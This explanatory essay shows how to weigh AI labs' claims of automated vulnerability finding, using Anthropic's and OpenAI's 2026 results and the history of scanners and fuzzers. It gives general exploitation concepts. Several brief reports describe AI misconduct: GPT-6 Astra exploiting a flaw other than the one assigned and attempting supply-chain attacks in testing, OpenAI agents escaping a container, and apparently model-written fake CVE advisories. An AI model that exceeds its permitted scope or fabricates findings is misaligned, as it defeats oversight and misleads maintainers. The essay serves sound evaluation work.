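# How to weigh AI labs' claims of automated hacking against the record of earlier claims

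## How software flaws are found, proved and exploited

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a security rule the software should enforce, such as by reading another customer's messages or running programs on someone else's machine. Security researchers look for vulnerabilities so that developers can fix them, while criminals and intelligence services look for them to break in. Both groups have long automated parts of the search, and the companies that build large language models now say their models can do much of it unaided. When Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that it could find and exploit zero-days (vulnerabilities the developers do not yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser. To decide how much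 of such an announcement to believe, forecasters and officials need to know the steps from a flaw to an attack and what counts as proof at each step.

### From a bug to harm

Many serious vulnerabilities are memory errors. Programmers using the languages C and C++ manage memory by hand, and a mistake can make a program read or write outside the space it reserved. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (Hassler, Görz and Lipp, 2025) attributes more than 70% of the reported vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser and in Apple's and Google's operating systems to memory errors.

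In an invented example, a phone's photo app uses a library, a reusable piece of code, to open pictures. A picture file can include a caption, preceded by a number giving its length. The programmer reserved 64 bytes of memory for the caption but forgot to check that the length was within that limit. A 200-byte caption therefore makes the library write 136 bytes past the end of the reserved space, overwriting whatever is stored next to it.

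How much the flaw matters depends first on who can reach the faulty line. Any stranger can trigger it if the app opens pictures that arrive in messages, but if the app opens only pictures the phone took, the flaw is little more than a bug. The next step is to make a file that crashes the app. This file, called a proof of concept, shows that the flaw is real but often shows nothing else. A crash can do damage when the program is a server that others depend on, but on a phone it is mostly a nuisance.

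To take control, the attacker must choose the stray bytes so that the program keeps running under the attacker's direction instead of stopping. Sometimes nothing useful is within reach, and the attack fails. Modern systems also have defences. Compilers can place a secret value beside the reserved space and check that it is intact. Operating systems shuffle the positions of code and data in memory, refuse to run data as code, and confine apps to a sandbox from which they can touch little else. One flaw seldom defeats all these defences, so attackers chain several vulnerabilities into one exploit, a working program or input that gains them something. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an attacker who can write anywhere in the core of the Linux operating system but, because of the shuffling, does not know what the write will hit. The attacker can find out by using a second flaw that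 leaks a memory address. It can be hard to tell in advance whether a defence applies. For one flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, Anthropic's staff might have assumed from the source code that the secret value would block an attack, and only the attempt to write an exploit revealed that the compiler had not inserted one.

The attacker then has to deliver the picture to people whose phones run the right version of the app. Meanwhile the maintainer, the person responsible for the library, may learn of the flaw and publish a patch. But the patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Until owners install it, the flaw is an N-day, meaning that it is publicly known but still open on many machines. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days. A tool that shortened the time from patch to exploit could therefore do harm without finding any new flaws. Even a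 thousand newly found crashes, on the other hand, might lead to no harm.

### How a fuzzer searches

A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. The most common kind is guided by coverage, meaning which parts of the code each input causes to run. In LLVM's *libFuzzer*, which comes with a widely used compiler, the user supplies sample inputs, here a handful of small pictures. The fuzzer picks one, randomly alters, inserts or deletes bytes, and runs the library on the result. If the altered picture reaches code that no earlier picture reached, the fuzzer keeps it for further changes. Otherwise it normally discards the picture. It repeats this cycle, for days if necessary, and saves any input that causes a crash.

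The manual illustrates this with a toy program that checks its input one character at a time and crashes only if the input begins with "HI!". Three random bytes have about a 1 in 16.8 million chance of matching (1 in 256 × 256 × 256). Coverage lets the fuzzer find the characters one at a time. An input that begins with H passes the first check and reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps it and varies it until a version begins with HI, then does the same for the exclamation mark. If every change hit the right byte, each character would take 256 tries on average, or 768 in all. Real changes often hit the wrong byte, yet the manual's sample run had reached four new stretches of code by input number 1,696.

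If the program had compared all three characters at once, a partly correct guess would have reached no new code, and the fuzzer would have had to guess all three together. LibFuzzer reduces this problem by watching the values that the program compares, but checksums are still an obstacle. Each chunk of a PNG picture has a checksum, and a random change to the chunk makes the checksum wrong, so the library may reject the file before it reads the caption. Testers commonly build a version of the program with such checks switched off.

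A library does nothing until another program calls it, so before a fuzzer can test one, somebody has to write an entry point, a short function that accepts any string of bytes and passes it to the part of the library under test. The function should be fast, behave the same way every time and, ideally, cover one narrow task. Hassler and colleagues note that writing it often takes considerable time and knowledge of the project. The fuzzer can find flaws only in code that the entry point reaches. If somebody wrote an entry point for pixels and none for captions, the fuzzer could run for years without executing the faulty line.

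In experiments on real software, many of the flaws that fuzzers missed in an XML reader, an encryption library and the PHP programming language were in code the fuzzers never ran. In a PDF library, a database engine and a PNG library, the fuzzers often ran the faulty code but did not produce the particular conditions that trigger the flaw. Another flaw existed only on 32-bit machines, so no fuzzer could trigger it in the 64-bit version that the researchers tested.

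### What a sanitizer can confirm

The caption flaw might not crash anything. If the stray bytes land on memory that the app never uses again, the picture opens normally and the fuzzer misses the flaw. Testers therefore build a test version of the program with a sanitizer, which reports memory errors as they occur. *AddressSanitizer*, by Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, describes the one that Google built. Google's sanitizer keeps a map with one byte for every eight bytes of memory, recording which of the eight the program may touch. It surrounds each object with a strip of forbidden bytes and marks memory as forbidden once the program has freed it. Before each read or write, added code checks the map. If the address is forbidden, the code stops the program and prints a report. The sixty-fifth byte of an overlong caption falls in the forbidden strip, so the sanitizer reports the error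 immediately.

LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* detects memory errors without human judgement, and its manual tells users who think they have seen a false alarm to look again. The tool can miss errors, however. A write may overshoot the guard strip beside an object and land inside another legitimate object, or a program may misuse a piece of memory so long after releasing it that the memory already serves another purpose. The checks also typically halve a program's speed, and the manual warns against shipping them in finished products.

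A sanitizer report is very good evidence that a program broke a memory rule on a particular input, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could supply that input. A careless entry point can call a library in a way that no real application does, causing a real error that has no practical consequence.

### Reading the code instead

Static analysers examine source code without running it. The simplest search for suspicious patterns, such as calls to functions that programmers often misuse, while more elaborate ones analyse the values a program could hold at each point. Static analysers need no entry point and can examine code that no test reaches. They can also raise false alarms, because an analyser that cannot determine whether an earlier check makes a line safe may flag the line anyway.

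Hassler and colleagues tested five static analysers and 13 fuzzers on 112 known vulnerabilities that the makers of a benchmark had put back into seven open-source programs. The fuzzers, with ten runs of 48 hours each, found 43. The analysers issued about 44,000 reports, and automatic matching credited them with 40 of the vulnerabilities, only ten of which the fuzzers had also found. But when two researchers read the 424 reports in the relevant functions, they could confirm that the analysers had identified only 12 vulnerabilities. By this stricter count, every tool missed at least 57 of the 112. Forty-eight hours is short compared with the continuous fuzzing that many important projects receive, so the exact share should not carry much weight. Still, if existing tools miss so many flaws, a claim that they missed a particular one is less impressive than it sounds.

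A language-model agent both reads and runs the code it examines. It consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, divides the work and filters the output. Carlini and colleagues describe a simple scaffold that places the program and its source code in an isolated environment and gives the model a short instruction to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, forms a hypothesis about where a flaw might be, and runs the program to test it, adding debugging aids where they help. It then outputs either a statement that it found nothing or a report with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce the flaw. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the scaffold assigns each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model has ranked most likely to contain something interesting. A final copy reviews each report and filters out the trivial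 ones.

Such an agent can in principle get past obstacles that stop a fuzzer. It can read the checksum routine and write a few lines of code to compute the correct value, and it can notice that captions have no length check without waiting for an input that happens to expose the flaw. But it can also produce a fluent, detailed report of a flaw that does not exist. For memory errors, the sanitizer shows whether the reported flaw is real.

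No comparable check exists for logic flaws. Suppose the photo app has a website where each album has a number in its address, and a user who changes the number sees a stranger's album. The program has not crashed or touched forbidden memory. It has done what its code prescribes, and only someone who knows that albums should be private can recognize the fault. The developer can dispute even that by saying that albums were meant to be public. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they do not have the near-perfect check for logic flaws that they have for memory errors. A lab's true-positive rate, the share of checked reports that describe a real flaw, therefore does not carry over from one kind of flaw to the other.

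### Numbers, scores and disclosure

Vulnerabilities that become public usually receive an entry, called a CVE, in the catalogue run by the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme. Software suppliers, research groups, national response teams and other organisations may assign CVEs. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the body closest to the product, often its supplier, gets the first opportunity to assign one. If the flaw is already public, that body has 72 hours before the decision passes to others. The assigner needs "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists, and if it cannot decide after an honest effort, it should err on the side of assigning. MITRE, the American non-profit that is the assigner of last resort, assesses the evidence "to the extent practical" and asks submitters to express a good-faith belief that the vulnerability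 is valid.

These rules suit a catalogue meant to give each problem a common name, but they make a CVE weak proof that a flaw exists. In July 2026 one GitHub account published 55 advisories, many of them for the database engine SQLite, and they reached official databases with severity scores as high as 9.8 out of 10. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, concluded that 54 of the 55 were fabrications, probably written by a language model. Berger works for JFrog, which sells software security products, but the method is easy to follow. It consists of comparing the advisories with the source code and running their proofs of concept under AddressSanitizer. Some advisories cited functions or line numbers that did not exist in the versions they named, and none of the SQLite proofs of concept that Berger describes caused a memory error. According to Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected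 CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, MITRE appeared to reject the whole batch on the day JFrog published Berger's findings.

Severity is judged separately, usually on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System's scale of 0 to 10. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists scores from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical in the current versions. The base score rates how bad a flaw could be, and version 4 lets users adjust it for active exploitation and their own organisation's circumstances, according to the security vendor Rapid7 (2023). The assigner often supplies the score, and the government used to add its own to every entry. NIST (2026), the standards agency that runs the database, stopped doing this in April 2026 after submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. It now gives priority to vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, those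 that affect federal systems and those in critical software, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026). Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the year's CVEs had passed that number by mid-November. The total reflects how hard people searched and how readily they filed, as well as how many flaws there were to find.

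Timing also makes verification harder. Under coordinated disclosure, a finder tells the maintainer privately and withholds the details while the maintainer prepares a patch. Anthropic allows at most 90 days plus a further 45. This protects users, but when a lab announces its results, outsiders often cannot inspect the most serious findings.

### From a demonstration to a judgement

If a lab announces that its model found the caption flaw and wrote an exploit that took over a test phone, a working exploit shows that the model can do this. To estimate how often it succeeds, a forecaster also needs the number of attempts and of false reports. Judging how much the model added requires a comparison with existing tools, since a fuzzer with an entry point for captions might have found the same flaw in an afternoon. The effect in the world depends on factors such as who else has the tool and how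 quickly phone owners install patches. There is already some evidence of an effect. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded from disclosure and exploitation statistics that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit vulnerabilities, though Google itself builds AI models and sells security services.

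## Splitting an announcement into claims that can be checked

AI labs often combine claims of very different strength in one announcement. An announcement that a model has found and exploited thousands of flaws could mean that it took over thousands of test machines, or that it wrote thousands of plausible reports and took over two machines. A reader should first list each claim separately and place it on a scale from a suspected flaw to actual harm.

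| Rung | What it means | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The model reports what looks like a flaw | The report itself |
| Reproduced flaw | Someone can trigger the fault again | A proof of concept, with a sanitizer report if it is a memory error |
| Exploitable flaw | An attacker could gain something from the fault | Control over what the program does next, or an expert's analysis |
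| Working exploit | A program or input does gain something in a test | A successful run |
| Complete attack on a defended target | The exploit takes an attacker from a realistic starting point to a useful result, despite the system's normal defences | A successful run against a standard installation |
| Use by real attackers | Somebody has used the exploit on a victim | Traces on victims' machines |

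In the photo app, a model's report that nothing checks the caption's length is a candidate. It becomes a reproduced flaw when a picture crashes the app. If the caption's extra bytes can control which code runs next, the flaw is exploitable. A picture that runs the tester's commands inside the app is a working exploit, even though the sandbox still confines those commands. A complete attack would need a picture that arrives in a message, escapes the sandbox and copies the owner's files from an ordinary phone. Fewer findings normally reach each higher rung, so when a sentence combines a large number with an alarming verb, the number may count findings on a lower rung than the verb describes.

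### What to record for each claim

For each claim, the reader should note the count, the number of attempts, the test conditions, the human help and the cost. The reader should also note what is being counted, such as flaws or successful exploits, because a model can exploit one flaw fifty times.

Test conditions include which defences were on, what the testers gave the model and whether it could have remembered the answer. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a task in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit its assigned flaw, then recalled a different, known flaw and used it to run its own code. Socket, which sells software security products, reasonably treats this as weaker evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar problems. OpenAI addressed this concern by building a benchmark from flaws disclosed after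 the model's training data ended. Anthropic had a similar problem when Claude Mythos Preview attacked known Linux flaws, because in a few cases the model referred to published walk-throughs. Partly for that reason, Carlini and colleagues put more weight on zero-days (previously unknown flaws).

Two results can differ only in how much human help the model had. Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD with no human help after the initial request. An independent security company had shown that Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. Readers can't tell from the word "autonomous" how much help a model had. Socket puts Astra's browser and kernel exploits under a heading about autonomous research, then describes the assessments as expert-supervised. A supervisor may only watch, or may steer the model away from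 dead ends.

A stated cost should include failed runs as well as successful ones. In Anthropic's search of the OpenBSD operating system, the run that found a 27-year-old flaw cost under $50. The flaw lets an attacker crash a machine remotely but not control it. The whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, and as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. That total also paid for several dozen other findings, so neither figure alone is the price of finding a flaw like this one.

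### Anthropic's Mythos Preview announcement

Anthropic said in its announcement of 7 April 2026 that Mythos Preview had identified thousands of zero-days, many of them critical. The technical post by Carlini and colleagues contains several separate claims.

| Claim | Rung | Conditions | Human help | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of serious flaws | A mixture of candidates and reproduced flaws | Over 99% unpatched, with details withheld | Contractors check reports before disclosure | Just under $20,000 for the OpenBSD search alone |
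| 181 Firefox engine exploits | Working exploit | Known flaws, with no sandbox | Anthropic supplied flaws that Opus 4.6 had found | Not given |
| Ten control-flow hijacks | Exploitable flaw | Fully patched open-source software, one run per entry point | None mentioned | Not given |
| Nearly a dozen Linux exploit chains | Working exploit | The attacker can already run programs on the machine | None mentioned | Under $2,000 for one comparable exploit of a known flaw |
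| Takeover of a FreeBSD file server | Complete attack | Remote attacker without a password; important defences did not apply | None after the initial request | Not given |

The Firefox result concerns the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the engine of Firefox 147, and Mozilla fixed them all in version 148. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit these flaws, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. In 29 more cases, it gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on, but did not complete an exploit.

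According to a footnote, the exploits attacked a test program imitating the part of Firefox that handles web content, "without the browser's process sandbox or other defense-in-depth mitigations". Against a real user, an attacker would still have been inside the sandbox and would have needed at least one more flaw to get out. The 181 are therefore working exploits but not complete attacks. The figure counts successful attempts rather than flaws, and several attempts may have used the same flaw. The success rate is also uncertain, since it would be 72% if Mythos Preview had 250 attempts and 20% if it had 900. If the two models had similar numbers of attempts, the improvement over Opus 4.6 is very large at either rate. The missing sandbox does not weaken this comparison because it was missing for both models.

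Later in the post, Carlini and colleagues write that all its exploits are on "the fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled". The footnote contradicts this for Firefox. The two detailed Linux examples, which use older, patched flaws, don't fit the claim either, because they require a network-administration permission that Carlini and colleagues say most hardened machines disable. The sentence introduces the part of the post on zero-day exploits, so the writers may have meant only those. Readers should rely on the specific descriptions over the general sentence.

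The ten hijacks come from a more orderly test. Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, a complete control-flow hijack, in which the input determines which instructions the program executes next. Opus 4.6 and its smaller sibling Sonnet 4.6 each produced 150 to 175 crashes at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5.

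Ten complete hijacks in 7,000 attempts is a rate of 0.14%. That is low, but Mythos Preview had only one attempt at each entry point, and many entry points may have led to no exploitable flaw. The comparison with older models is informative because Anthropic stated the number of attempts and gave those models the same task. Mythos Preview crashed the programs a little over twice as often as Opus 4.6 did, while complete hijacks rose from zero to ten, so it improved most at turning a crash into control of the program. An input that works at a test entry point may never reach a real application, so these results are best classed as exploitable flaws.

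The claim of thousands of flaws is the broadest and was the hardest to check. Outsiders could inspect fewer than 1% of the findings (fewer than 50 if the total was 5,000), because maintainers had not yet patched the rest. Carlini and colleagues themselves write at one point of "potential vulnerabilities". Contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand. A sanitizer can confirm memory errors in the remaining reports, so those count as reproduced flaws, but unreviewed logic flaws were still candidates.

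Anthropic published 15 cryptographic fingerprints so that some of the hidden findings could be checked later. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file. Nobody can recover the file from the code, but once Anthropic releases the file, anyone can confirm that it matches. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the fingerprints prove only that Anthropic held certain files in April, and that the files could have been empty. The method protects against a lab inventing its evidence afterwards, but 15 files, some of which concern the same flaw, cannot support a count in the thousands.

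Near the top of the ladder, the evidence is individual cases. The FreeBSD exploit gave an attacker anywhere on the internet full control of a server running a common file-sharing service. The flaw has a CVE, and Carlini and colleagues explain the attack in detail. But FreeBSD's defences against this attack were unusually weak, because the compiler had left out the secret value and the system did not randomise the kernel's location in memory. Mythos Preview also found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely, because the kernel's layered defences stopped it.

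The most alarming browser result was a web page that let an attacker write to the core of the visitor's operating system. The model found the browser flaws and built the first exploit alone, but Anthropic's staff then worked with it to increase the severity. The result was a complete attack if it worked as described, though at the time outsiders had only a cryptographic fingerprint.

### OpenAI's Linux kernel run

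OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, dated 4 November 2026, reports one run of an automated pipeline on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Groups of AI agents search the code for flaws, and later stages validate the findings, assess whether they are exploitable and generate patches. The next day, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model for this kind of work, which it describes as trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within limits that researchers set.

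The run suits the ladder because several rungs have a count. The last column divides the total cost of about $1.2 million by each count.

| Stage | Count | Share of previous stage | Total cost divided by count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 2,308 | – | $520 |
| Reproduced flaws | 1,724 | 75% | $700 |
| Working exploits that gained root | 948 | 55% | $1,270 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 304 | 32% | $3,950 |

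About 41% of the candidates ended in a working exploit. The summary at the top of OpenAI's post gives the 948 flaws and the $1.2 million. The count of 1,724 appears in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Axios. The summary does not include the 2,308 candidates or the 304 reports, so the rates that depend on them are less certain than the 55%.

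The 32% differs in meaning from the other rates, because a candidate that fails to reproduce is probably a false alarm or a flaw the pipeline couldn't trigger, while an unreported exploit may just not have been checked and sent to the maintainers yet. Some of the 304 may also be reproduced flaws for which the pipeline produced no exploit. The share does limit what outsiders could have confirmed, since maintainers can't assess a flaw they haven't seen.

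Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, gives a cost of roughly $1,280 per flaw, which implies a total of about $1.21 million. This figure is fairer than the $50 for the OpenBSD run because it spreads the cost of the failures over the successes. It includes finding the flaws and generating patches, which an attacker could skip. It leaves out the salaries of the people who built the pipeline and any time spent checking its output. An attacker who needs one exploit would not have to pay for 948, but would need a model of similar ability. At release, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers.

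According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws with the same scaffold. The newer model exploited 948, or 5.7 times as many. A better scaffold cannot explain that increase, but a larger budget could if OpenAI spent more on the later run. The 948 are distinct flaws, while Anthropic's 181 are successful attempts, so their ratio is meaningless. Anthropic's count of nearly a dozen Linux exploit chains is more comparable, but each chain used two to four flaws.

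It is less clear how many of the 948 were zero-days. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in the subheading of *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* that a third of the flaws "were being publicly discussed". If other people had raised those flaws first, the model rediscovered them, but if the discussion followed OpenAI's own reports to public mailing lists, they could still have been new when the model found them. The difference matters much more for a claim about discovering flaws than for one about writing exploits.

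OpenAI made other claims for GPT-6 Cyber that need their own entries. Bot Mutiny reports that the model produced reproducible tests for 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classified as high severity. Reproduction and Mozilla's judgement give these flaws stronger confirmation than most of the thousands of flaws Anthropic reported had in April, although the claim sits lower on the ladder than the Linux exploits. OpenAI also rated the model's hacking ability "Critical" under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for classifying dangerous capabilities. The rating is a judgement about what the model could do, so it doesn't count as a further demonstration.

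### What local root gives an attacker

All 948 of OpenAI's exploits are for local privilege escalation, in which someone who can already run programs as an ordinary user becomes root. Root is the administrator account on a Linux machine, and it can read every file, install any program and switch off security software.

SC Media's *‘Copy Fail’ bug can obtain root privileges in Linux distributions since 2017* describes a flaw that let a 732-byte script turn any level of access into root on essentially every version of Linux shipped since 2017. The danger is greatest where strangers share a machine, such as a university server or a service that runs its customers' code. Such a flaw can also help an attacker who has already broken in another way. For example, an attacker who had used the caption flaw to get inside the photo app could use a kernel flaw to take over the rest of the phone, if the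 sandbox let the app reach the faulty part of the kernel.

An attacker can use local privilege escalation only after getting onto the machine some other way, such as with an account, a stolen password or another flaw. Even root may be confined to a container, a walled-off environment that shares a kernel with others. Many companies run programs in containers. In Red Hat's *fragnesia and friends when page cache vulnerabilities keep coming back*, an employee describes using Copy Fail inside a container on OpenShift, the company's own product. The employee became root in the container almost immediately but couldn't escape to the machine underneath. Red Hat has a commercial interest in that result, and one person's failure to escape doesn't show that nobody could. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's own agents did escape from a container using a Linux kernel flaw, and that the US government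 then listed the flaw as known to be exploited, although criminals had apparently not used it.

The 948 exploits therefore show that the model could repeatedly complete one valuable stage of an attack. A reader could count one of them as a complete attack only after confirming that an ordinary user could reach the flaw on a standard Linux installation and that the attacker needed nothing beyond root access. Both conditions could hold on a shared server. A stranger attacking over the internet would have to combine the same exploit with other steps.

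### Anthropic's attack chains

Anthropic followed its April results with five attack chains in October 2026. An attack chain is a series of steps, each of which must put the attacker in a position to take the next. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) had explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were worried because Mythos Preview could both turn flaws into exploit primitives and combine those primitives into complete attacks. An exploit primitive is a single capability that is useful to an attacker, such as writing to a forbidden part of memory.

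A chain that works from beginning to end is at least a working exploit. The five chains count as complete attacks on defended targets if the targets had their normal defences and the model started with no more access than a real attacker would have. If testers gave the model an account inside the network, for example, the chain shows what could follow a break-in but not the break-in itself. Readers also need the number of attempts to calculate a success rate from the five successes. Even on realistic targets, a lab's own test cannot show that real attackers are using such chains.

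### Headlines that climb, and replies that miss

According to OpenAI's summary, the pipeline "validated and generated patches for" 948 flaws. Generating a patch is an early step in fixing software, because a maintainer must then accept it, distributors must ship it and owners must install it. In Fadilpašić's headline, however, the model had "found and patched" nearly 1,000 flaws, and Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, wrote that OpenAI had "found and fixed" them. Both versions are more reassuring than the evidence allows. OpenAI's own title encouraged the mistake by referring to a thousand fewer paths to root, which is true only once the patches are on people's machines.

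Kovacs's headline, that AI agents "got root on Linux", is accurate about the tests, but a hurried reader could think that agents had broken into other people's computers. Missing context had a similar effect in coverage of Anthropic's announcement. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* compares the 181 Firefox exploits with the earlier model's two, but that passage doesn't mention that the sandbox was absent, which makes the exploits seem closer to complete attacks than they were. Under that headline, readers could also take 181 as the number of zero-days the model discovered, although it did not discover these flaws and Mozilla had already patched them.

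A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by refuting a claim the lab did not make. Someone might reply to OpenAI that none of the 948 flaws lets a stranger break into a server over the internet. That may well be true, but OpenAI claimed local privilege escalation, which this doesn't refute. Similarly, pointing out that no criminal has used the exploits would be a good answer to a headline about a wave of attacks, and it is relevant to how urgently a government should act, but it doesn't show whether the exploits work.

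The 181 Firefox exploits were tested without the browser's sandbox, so they would not have taken over a real user's computer. This does not show that Mythos Preview could not escape a browser sandbox. Carlini and colleagues separately describe an exploit that combined four flaws to escape one, and that claim needs its own test on the browser as users run it.

A useful objection addresses the specific claim that the lab made. For the Linux run, a critic could ask whether the 948 exploits work for an ordinary user on the versions of Linux that companies install, or only on a kernel built for testing with unusual features switched on. Kernel maintainers could answer by running a random sample of the exploits on standard installations. OpenAI's count would shrink if most of them failed. If most worked, the fact that the flaws are only local would still limit who could use them, but would no longer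 be a reason to doubt the count.

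## Automated hacking milestones from 1995 to 2020 and what followed them

Long before language models, researchers, companies and governments announced programs that could find or exploit software flaws by themselves. These announcements are useful to a forecaster because enough time has passed to see what came of them. Some caused alarm that later events did not justify, while others attracted little notice but eventually changed how large companies test software.

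### SATAN and the alarm of 1995

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks) free on the internet. SATAN probed other machines over a network, listed the weaknesses it recognised and explained how to fix them. It could not discover new flaws. The Independent reported that every flaw SATAN identified was already public, although in practice only dedicated network administrators knew where to find the information. SATAN made that information available to anyone who downloaded it. According to an advisory by the CERT Coordination Center, a Carnegie Mellon University team that collected reports of break-ins, SATAN could also probe machines its user had not named, including machines that belonged to somebody else.

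Many people expected SATAN to cause serious harm. *Quotes about SATAN*, a collection of reactions, quotes the Oakland Tribune comparing its release to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 random addresses, and one person warning that people could die. The Los Angeles Times article *Author of Satan Computer Program Fired* reported that many security experts were outraged and that Silicon Graphics had dismissed Farmer. In Farrow's *Interview with Dan Farmer* (2014), Farmer recalls that the company let him choose between withholding the program, giving it only to customers, turning it into a product, or leaving, and that he chose to leave.

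Some specialists were calmer. CIAC, the US Department of Energy's incident-response team, wrote that a system's safety would depend on who used SATAN on it first. On the mailing list Bugtraq, the developer of ISS, an older scanner, said that attackers had their own tools anyway and that he didn't understand the hysteria. He had a rival product to promote, but the evidence from the following months mostly supports him.

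In July, CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Summary CS-95:01* (1995) listed the most common attacks of recent weeks: forging network addresses, recording passwords with hidden programs and attacking NFS, a system for sharing files. The summary does not mention SATAN, but it says that programs to automate the NFS attacks had become widespread. SATAN checked for some NFS weaknesses, so attackers may have used it to choose targets. However, CERT had already warned about NFS in 1994. In September, CERT's *CERT Summary CS-95:02* (1995) reported that intruders were scanning large ranges of addresses with ISS, the older tool.

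The annual totals show no wave of attacks either. The CERT Coordination Center counted 1,334 incidents in 1993, 2,341 in 1994 and 2,412 in 1995, so growth fell from 75% to 3% in the year of SATAN's release. The slowdown may partly reflect changes in reporting and counting, since CERT explained that other response teams now received many of the reports, experienced sites handled repeat incidents themselves, and its own staff had become better at merging related reports. Those changes could hide a modest increase in attacks, but hardly the catastrophe that the press had predicted.

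Scanners of this kind later became standard equipment for defenders, though adoption was never complete. Brookings' *Cyber Grand Challenge contrasts today's cybersecurity risks*, a commentary on a 2016 hacking contest, noted that some organisations still forbade scanning on their networks for fear of crashing a fragile server.

### Fuzzing, from random characters to continuous testing

Fuzzing caused much less alarm than SATAN but had a much larger effect. Barton Miller, Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So, of the University of Wisconsin, fed random characters to about 90 standard Unix programs and reported the results in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990). Between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or hung on each version of Unix they tried. Their fuzzer did not track which code it had reached, and they checked only whether the program stopped working. Most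 of these programs ran with only the user's privileges, so a crash usually gave an attacker nothing.

Miller's group published the tools and results from its first study, but when it repeated the study in 1995, many of the same bugs had still not been fixed, even though they were easy to find.

Fuzzing came to require less effort, and who paid for it changed. In 2013 Michał Zalewski, a security engineer at Google, released American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a free coverage-guided fuzzer. It needed little preparation and found flaws in much widely used software. Goodman and Dinaburg, who worked at the security company Trail of Bits, wrote in *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* (2018) that coverage-guided fuzzers were commonplace by then.

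Google started OSS-Fuzz in 2016, partly in response to Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that let strangers read web servers' memory. DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) reports that the flaw left half a million servers vulnerable and went unnoticed for nearly two and a half years. OSS-Fuzz continuously runs fuzzers on open-source projects, using Google's machines and entry points supplied by each project. Maintainers receive private reports before the details become public. By August 2023, Google credited the service with helping to find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects.

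These are Google's own counts, and they mostly cover reproduced flaws, since OSS-Fuzz doesn't try to write exploits. Attackers can run the same fuzzers, but private reporting gives maintainers a head start, and repeated testing catches new mistakes soon after programmers make them. Defenders of the participating projects probably gained more than attackers did, although nobody can count the attacks that would otherwise have happened.

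### Coverity and SAGE

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security began paying for scans of open-source code with a static analyser made by Coverity. Adam Finney of the CHERI Alliance writes that the programme covered more than 150 projects, 53 of them in detail, and led developers to fix about 6,000 defects. Finney promotes a hardware design that competes with such scanning, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate its success. The defects may include slow memory leaks and crashes that no attacker could cause, so the total cannot be compared with a count of vulnerabilities.

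Coverity continued the scans as a free service, so defenders benefited from them long after the government's contract ended. But although OpenSSL was among the scanned projects, Coverity's analyser had not flagged Heartbleed when the bug became public in 2014, and the company had to add a new check to catch it.

At Microsoft, Patrice Godefroid, Michael Levin and David Molnar built a tool called SAGE around symbolic execution, a technique that treats a program's input as a set of unknowns in a system of equations. Suppose a photo library reads a caption only if a picture begins with a particular eight-digit number. A fuzzer may have to guess the number, but a symbolic executor records the comparison as an equation, and a constraint solver computes an input that satisfies it. Each decision in the program can double the number of paths to explore, and every step takes far longer than it would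 in a normal run. SAGE limited this work by starting from a real file, following its path through the program, and solving for small changes that would lead down a different path.

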